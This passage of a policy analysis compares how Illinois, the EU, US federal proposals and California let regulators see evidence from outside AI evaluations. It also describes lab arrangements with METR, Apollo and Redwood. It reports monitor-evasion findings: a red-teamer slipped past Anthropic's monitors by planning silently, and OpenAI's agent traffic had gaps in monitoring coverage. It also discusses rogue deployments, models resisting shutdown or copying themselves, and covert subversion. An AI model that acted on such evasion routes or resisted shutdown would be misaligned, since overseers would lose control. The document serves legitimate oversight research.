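- whether the developer substantially complied, with any material deviations and the reasons for them;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework;
- the auditor's methods and the nature of the information it reviewed;
- who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor managed them.

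The lead auditor has to sign it. An official who received all this would be much better off than one with only a transparency report, because they would know what the auditor looked at as well as what it concluded.

The auditor sends its report to the developer, not to the state. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted version and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Officials who ask for the report are entitled to it "with redactions", and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report.

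If an auditor finds a serious gap in a developer's protection against biological misuse, the developer has good reason to remove the details from the public version, since they might help an attacker. The same details can be missing from the state's copy. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. Officials would then know that the auditor found something about biology but not how serious it was, which is what they most need to know.

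There may be a way around this. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law if the state comes to possess them, so legislators evidently thought that it sometimes would. The Attorney General might obtain them in an investigation or a lawsuit, or a developer might volunteer them. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five more years, but the audit provisions set no retention period for the working papers.

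An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence, so the developer does not have to pause a release or accept the auditor's recommendations. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for an initial violation and up to $3 million for a repeat. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest. Bad publicity may well worry a developer more, although the developer controls the redactions to the document that would cause it.

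Illinois officials will receive other information directly. Every three months, large developers must normally send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. To prove a statement was false, the state would probably need the evidence that the audit provisions don't entitle it to see.

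### Europe can open the model

The EU does not require an outside evaluation of every powerful model either. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" must itself evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and document the work. The EU differs in how much officials can demand afterwards. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

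The Commission can begin by using Article 91 to request the technical documentation that developers must keep, which covers their evaluation methods and results, and any further information it needs to judge whether they have complied. Presumably this could include an outside evaluator's full report and test logs. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. This power partly addresses Martino Lena's complaint that developers need not reveal the choices behind their safety claims. The Commission can ask what counted as a conclusive test, or why testing stopped when it did, but only if it knows to raise those questions.

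Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model through the software interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. None of the three American state laws provides for an evaluator who works for the regulator.

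Some of those experts can come from the Act's scientific panel, which can also alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A 2025 implementing regulation limits the panel to 60 members, and Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Because the panel has to cover many fields, only a few members will suit any one evaluation.

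The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for these evaluations, including how the Commission selects the experts, to further implementing rules. Much of what the experts can learn depends on arrangements such as how long they get and whether they can test a version without safeguards. Legal access also does not solve the problems of method, luck and evaluation awareness that any other evaluator would face.

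If the Commission finds a serious problem, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 200 times the most Illinois can seek for a repeat violation.

Europe covers routine outside evaluation in its Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that gives developers one way to show they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models for systemic risks, in addition to testing them itself. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators,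 for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it means that a shortage of evaluators excuses developers from using them.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model before release, redacted only where national security law requires. The report should include or link to any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements permit. So a confidentiality clause between a developer and its evaluator could keep the evaluator's report from the AI Office, which would then have to use its formal powers to get it. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

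### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The bill would require the largest developers to publish reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and submit to independent audits. An independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

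This test is more demanding than the one in Illinois, because the auditor would judge whether the plan is good enough as well as whether the company followed it. It would also leave a private organisation to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, unless Congress or an agency does so first. According to DLA Piper, a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

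The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of 29 September 2026, is not legally binding. President Trump, who signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called it "morally binding". Each company promises to set up internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. As the National Law Review explains, the accord includes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or how they should test.

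Under the accord, the audit report goes to the company's board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish it or show it to any official. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems, which could help if committee members are willing to delay a profitable release. But a government that wanted to rely on one of these audits would have to take the company's word for what the auditor found. The document says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

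### What California's November report recommends

The most ambitious plan so far came from an order Newsom issued on 18 September, which asked state agencies to work out within two months how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the agencies had to consider, among other measures, placing independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators with a state credential, inside developers' laboratories. Newsom had signed the state's two laws on evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, earlier that month, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither requires a developer to hire an evaluator.

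The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report only makes recommendations, which have no legal force unless legislators pass them into law. Legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

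The report's main change would be to take the choice of standard away from developers. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposal, the state would set baseline safety standards, and outside organisations would test and verify developers' work throughout training, development and deployment. This would largely remove the weakness of the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by following a feeble plan. The size of the improvement would depend on the quality of the state's standards, which the state would have to keep revising as models changed.

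Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests. CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical competence. The report also suggests, less firmly than its other proposals, that California "consider" having officials assign evaluations to IVOs, so that developers would no longer choose their own examiners. It also recommends a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. It seems that developers would still pay for evaluations even if they no longer chose the evaluators.

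UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, reports that IVOs would need sufficient access to the models and would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. This recommendation got less attention than the "kill switch", but it may be the most important one for a regulator that has to rely on other people's tests. In the earlier example of a gap in biological safeguards, the officials would learn what the gap was, while the public could still get a redacted version.

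Unredacted findings, however, can leave out the raw data. Even if an IVO reported in full that a model failed to complete a cyberattack, the state would need the transcripts to rescore the attempts. If legislators want officials to be able to check an IVO's work, they should add a right to see its logs and working papers. This would create little extra work for IVOs, since a competent evaluator keeps such records anyway.

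In an emergency, the developer would have the first responsibility for containing its model, and officials would use the shutdown power if it could not or would not act. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people were losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, without prior court review, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

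To be able to shut down a model, the developer would prepare procedures with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and cutting off access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent organisations would regularly test these procedures, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The article concedes that a model already running on independent servers outside the developer's control is hard to disable.

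This power would make the quality of outside evaluations matter much more. Officials who have to find "compelling evidence" within hours will probably turn to the IVO that knows the model, with no time for a second opinion. A mistake in either direction would be harmful. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June over a narrow flaw in its safeguards, and the harm could be far worse if officials wrongly decided that a model was under control.

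Several other recommendations would give the state more information:

- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

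The report covers only catastrophic risk. CalMatters notes that the report leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children, though its co-authors argue that credentialed evaluators would make those harms easier to test for later.

The recommendations have some political support. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with the Legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". In the remark CalMatters quotes, he doesn't mention unredacted findings or state assignment of evaluators, which are less dramatic and may be easier to drop in negotiation. Anthropic said it was encouraged, in a statement from Cuéllar, the former Carnegie author who is now its chief global affairs officer.

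### Where regulators get evidence

In this table, "evidence" means material officials could examine themselves, such as test records, a full report or the model. "Conclusion" means someone else's summary or verdict.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Outside check, and against what | Evidence the regulator gets or can demand | What it gets only as a conclusion | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
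| California, SB 53: in force | None required | No express right to test records | Developer's risk summaries and incident reports | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act: starts 1 January 2027 | None required | No audit report to request | Developer's risk assessments and incident reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Illinois, SB 315: starts 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual audit against the Act's rules and the developer's own framework | Auditor's methods and findings, minus redactions; no express right to the rest | Redacted parts of the audit; summaries of internal-use risk | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
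| EU AI Act: enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office or appointed experts may evaluate, against the Act's duties | Documents on request; access to the model, including source code | Whatever it does not use its powers to check | Required fixes, restriction or withdrawal; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | Independent evaluation for systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer's model report, almost unredacted | Outside evaluators' work, where confidentiality keeps their reports back | Enforcement under the AI Act |
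| FRONTIER Act: a bill | Independent organisation judges whether safety protocols are adequate | Depends on the final text | The organisation's verdict | Depends on the final text |
| White House Accord: voluntary | External auditor checks the company's controls; no set standard | None | Nothing, unless the company chooses to share it | Board committee should ensure a fix |
| California's November report: recommendations only | Licensed IVOs test against state standards | Unredacted findings | Test results, unless legislators add a right to the raw data | Emergency shutdown in extreme cases |

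## How are outside evaluations arranged, and what may evaluators see and publish?

Outside Europe, the law mostly leaves developers and evaluators to agree on what an evaluator may see and publish. They usually do this in a contract before testing begins, so the report that officials read contains only what the contract allowed.

Evaluators' contracts with developers vary widely. One evaluator may use a model over the internet like any customer, while another gets a desk in the developer's office and a company laptop. Evaluators who wanted to see more have often had to give the developer more control over what they published. They have begun to get more access without giving up as much of that control, though this has changed more at some companies than at others.

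### A short test through the public interface

In the simplest design, the evaluator sends tasks to the model through the interface that customers use, then records and scores the answers. This requires almost nothing from the developer, and the evaluator can do it without telling them. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of the nonprofit's evaluations, marks three as having no company involvement. All three tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR didn't need the companies' permission to publish.

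This design suits questions about what customers can get out of a model, because the evaluator and the customers use the same system. It can miss whatever customers don't see, such as unreleased models, the developer's training methods and how its own staff use AI.

Those hidden facts can matter as much as the score. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, partly because it believed that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which no test score could have shown. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post.

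A developer can also give evaluators early access to its model. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unfinished versions since GPT-4, and it lets some outside teams choose their own methods. Early access lets evaluators raise problems before release, though the finished version may behave differently.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The warning is plausible, if only because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

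### A review of the developer's own work

An evaluator can read the developer's account of its own tests and look for flaws, instead of testing the model. METR did this for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Because someone with the weights can train the safeguards away, OpenAI tried this first. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity to see whether it would reach the level OpenAI calls "High".

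METR (2025) received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI had already trained in this way. METR then questioned the researchers. OpenAI let METR suggest better elicitation or additional tests only if they bore on catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

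METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so this test could decide whether a new model counted as "High". OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because an earlier one had overestimated performance, an error that rerunning the old test would have repeated.

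OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, probably because it considered one urgent request only partly met. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to bring out the model's capabilities, but not whether the result was below OpenAI's threshold.

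OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference, in the discussion of those same criteria, to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote, so readers know that the two versions differ but not how.

METR (2026) had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, because Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other materials. But METR wrote separate reviews of two versions, one dated 11 February and a revised one that it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised one in content, though not necessarily in wording. An official who reads that METR reviewed the report should therefore check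 which version it reviewed.

Anthropic now divides outside review among several organizations. For its August 2026 risk report, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October and the one on automated research in November, while SecureBio reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons. Each reviewer knows its subject, but an official should ask who, if anyone, reviewed the rest of the report. Any reviewer also has to assume that the developer ran the tests it describes and answered the reviewer's questions honestly.

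### An on-site test of the safeguards

Developers run AI agents on their own systems and use monitoring software to catch agents that misbehave. Outsiders can't test that software through the public interface, so a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR published the results in March 2026.

The researcher found several new weaknesses and got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The researcher could plan silently, and would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The conclusion is reasonable for today's models, but it would no longer hold if later models could plan without writing the plan down.

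The exercise covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. One person working for three weeks can prove that a system has weaknesses, but would struggle to show that none remain.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sending one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the premises. They also found several new weaknesses.

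METR also examined how much of the agents' traffic the monitoring system covered. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. Suppose the monitor catches 95 percent of the misbehaviour in the traffic it examines. It would then catch between about 71 and 89 percent of all misbehaviour if misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, or less if agents misbehave more in unmonitored traffic. In this example, an evaluator who tested the monitor only on recorded examples would report 95 percent and miss the misbehaviour in unmonitored traffic.

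OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received a broad summary about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. However, CNA reports that they expect more openness in future evaluations.

OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. An official reading the public summary would therefore know that the system had weaknesses in July but would have only OpenAI's word that they have been fixed. A short return visit by the same two researchers would resolve much of this uncertainty.

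### One assessment of four companies

Most evaluations examine a single model around the time of its release. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to find risks from misalignment, and it tried this approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

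Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, the pace of progress, and how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged the means from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. It judged the motive mainly from real incidents and cheating in its own tests, and put little weight on staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It concluded that the agents could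 plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Some of METR's evidence depended on inside information that a tester with a customer account could only have guessed at. METR judged that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because of what it had learned about the models' architecture. According to METR, the companies' best models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

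The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies to account. Any participant could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad.

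Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It states in the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. Officials should ask for a statement like this in every report, but they would still have to trust the evaluator's view of what is important. In this report, METR left out several details that supported its main claims and did not note each removal.

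METR's wish to stay on good terms with the companies also affected what it wrote. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This is understandable for a group that hopes to repeat the exercise, but for a regulator with a small staff, a comparison might be the most valuable part, because it would show which company to inspect first. The private reports probably come closer to what an official needs, and the EU's AI Office could presumably ask a company for its copy.

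### A team inside the developer

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reviewers who work from requested documents have to know what to ask for, whereas embedded evaluators can come across a problem in an internal system, ask the person responsible about it and follow up on the answer.

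UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little better than it is, because bank inspectors work for and report to the regulator, while METR is there by agreement with Anthropic and doesn't have to report to any official.

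METR is the only evaluator with this much access. NDTV, carrying a Reuters report, describes a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
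- In the top tier, evaluators have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to those in the middle tier.

The same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

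Even evaluators with very good access have too much to read. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A team of six at a large developer will face the same difficulty throughout its stay.

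### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined arrangement. According to announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a team of six will spend four months testing four claims about "subversion", meaning covert work by a model against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, saved versions from training, relevant training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

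METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model and records of what it did. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

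| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI pre-approves staff; others need OpenAI's involvement | Transluce: pre-approved researchers; no detailed terms announced for the others |
| Internal messages | Probably included in access to internal systems | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
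| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | No end date announced; METR's first phase covers one training run |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI redacts confidential information before publication |
| Veto over findings | None | None for unfavourable findings, but limits on what staff say | No detailed terms announced |

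Press accounts disagree about whether METR may see the architecture of Anthropic's models. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists the same three as things that staff may not share. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* puts certain details of the architecture among the material that Anthropic may redact, which suggests that METR can see those details but not publish them. The difference matters because, in the report on four companies, METR's confidence in monitoring rested partly on information about architecture. Without that information, the embedded team may be unable to say whether a new Claude model still has to write its reasoning down.

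Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it can confirm it from the logs. Otherwise, OpenAI can decline to attest to it, and Apollo can then say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

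There is a decent reason for this rule, since people misremember things and a casual remark is weak evidence. But some of the most useful things employees know, such as which warnings a manager ignored, are never logged. On those matters the rule comes close to a veto. An official who reads that OpenAI refused an attestation should ask OpenAI what the attestation was about.

### Whether this is "employee-like access"

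On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of such access, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

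Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

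Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but much of the magazine's criticism is based on the announcements themselves. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR wrote then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

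OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

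The critics seem right about the promise. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would struggle to do the job. The lack of standards doesn't explain much, since Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House Accord commitments, which are weaker than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge.

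The agreements may still produce good evidence. Apollo mostly needs the training data and the saved versions of the model to find out whether training rewarded subversion, and it is getting a selection of both. Mowshowitz, who makes the same criticism of the terms, is glad that the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. The narrow terms do the most harm when nobody outside the company knows what the problem is yet, because an evaluator then needs an employee to mention it. Anthropic has given its best terms to only one organisation, and SecureBio still needs approval to publish at all.

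### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

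KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

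OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a thorough investigation and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It said that it forgives good-faith mistakes, that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations, and that it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific about what the researchers had done.

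Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, and a researcher could both mishandle secrets and annoy the company by raising safety concerns. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make OpenAI's embedded evaluations less informative. OpenAI employees know that a colleague whose job was to talk to an evaluator says he was fired for how he did it. Under Apollo's terms, employees who aren't on the approved list also can't talk substantively with the evaluators unless OpenAI hears about it first.

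## How much does a favourable report prove?

Even when an evaluator has good access, finds nothing wrong and is free to say so, an official has to decide how much reassurance to take from the report. Investors have the same problem with financial audits. Auditors address it by stating how confident they are in their conclusion, based on the work they did.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors of a company's annual accounts normally aim for reasonable assurance, which means high confidence, though not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. To reach this level of assurance, auditors test the company's controls, trace a sample of transactions back to the invoices, ask banks to confirm balances and watch staff count the stock. They then give a positive opinion,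 stating that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

Limited assurance is cheaper and more common for interim figures. The auditor mostly questions managers and checks whether the numbers make sense compared with each other and with last year's. The auditor then gives a conclusion in negative form, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

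Suppose a company's accounts say its warehouse is full when it is half empty. An auditor who watches the stock count will probably find out, but one who only asks the manager why stock has risen may get a plausible answer and truthfully report that nothing came to their attention.

Many AI evaluations sound like the first kind of work but are closer to the second. "We found no evidence that the model can help build a weapon" is a negative conclusion, and its value depends on how hard the evaluator looked and how much it accepted from the developer without checking.

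### Four levels for AI

Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their account of each level and of how ready the field was in January 2026. The column on what an audit could miss is partly inferred from their statement that only auditors at the highest level can rule out serious deception by the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
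|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information, mainly about one system | Problems elsewhere in the company; selective or false information | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, across the company | Well-planned deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
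| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to do without trust in the company's honesty | Honest mistakes by the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all of its internal AI agents. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring software on examples from the developer and accept the claim that it covers every agent. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the claim with internal records and interview engineers, and would have a good chance of finding traffic that bypassed the monitor, as METR did at OpenAI. But doctored records could easily fool that auditor. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to establish that the records were genuine and complete, which is why the top levels require new technology as well as more staff.

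In January, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. Even this was ambitious, because most outside assessments then used only public information and products anyone could buy.

Two METR evaluations from the autumn of 2026 suggest how far practice has moved since. Both asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the first, a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days through a software interface. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR said that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. An official could not properly cite the evaluation as proof that Opus 5.5 was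 safe, because METR did not investigate that question.

The second evaluation took 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews. It had roughly the access that AAL-2 requires, as did METR's earlier assessment of four companies. But the second evaluation covered only one question at one company, and Anthropic's own researchers collected much of the data. Evaluators have now partly achieved AAL-2, which was only a proposal before. Neither evaluation could have ruled out a determined attempt to deceive METR, so evaluators still seem far from reaching the top two levels.

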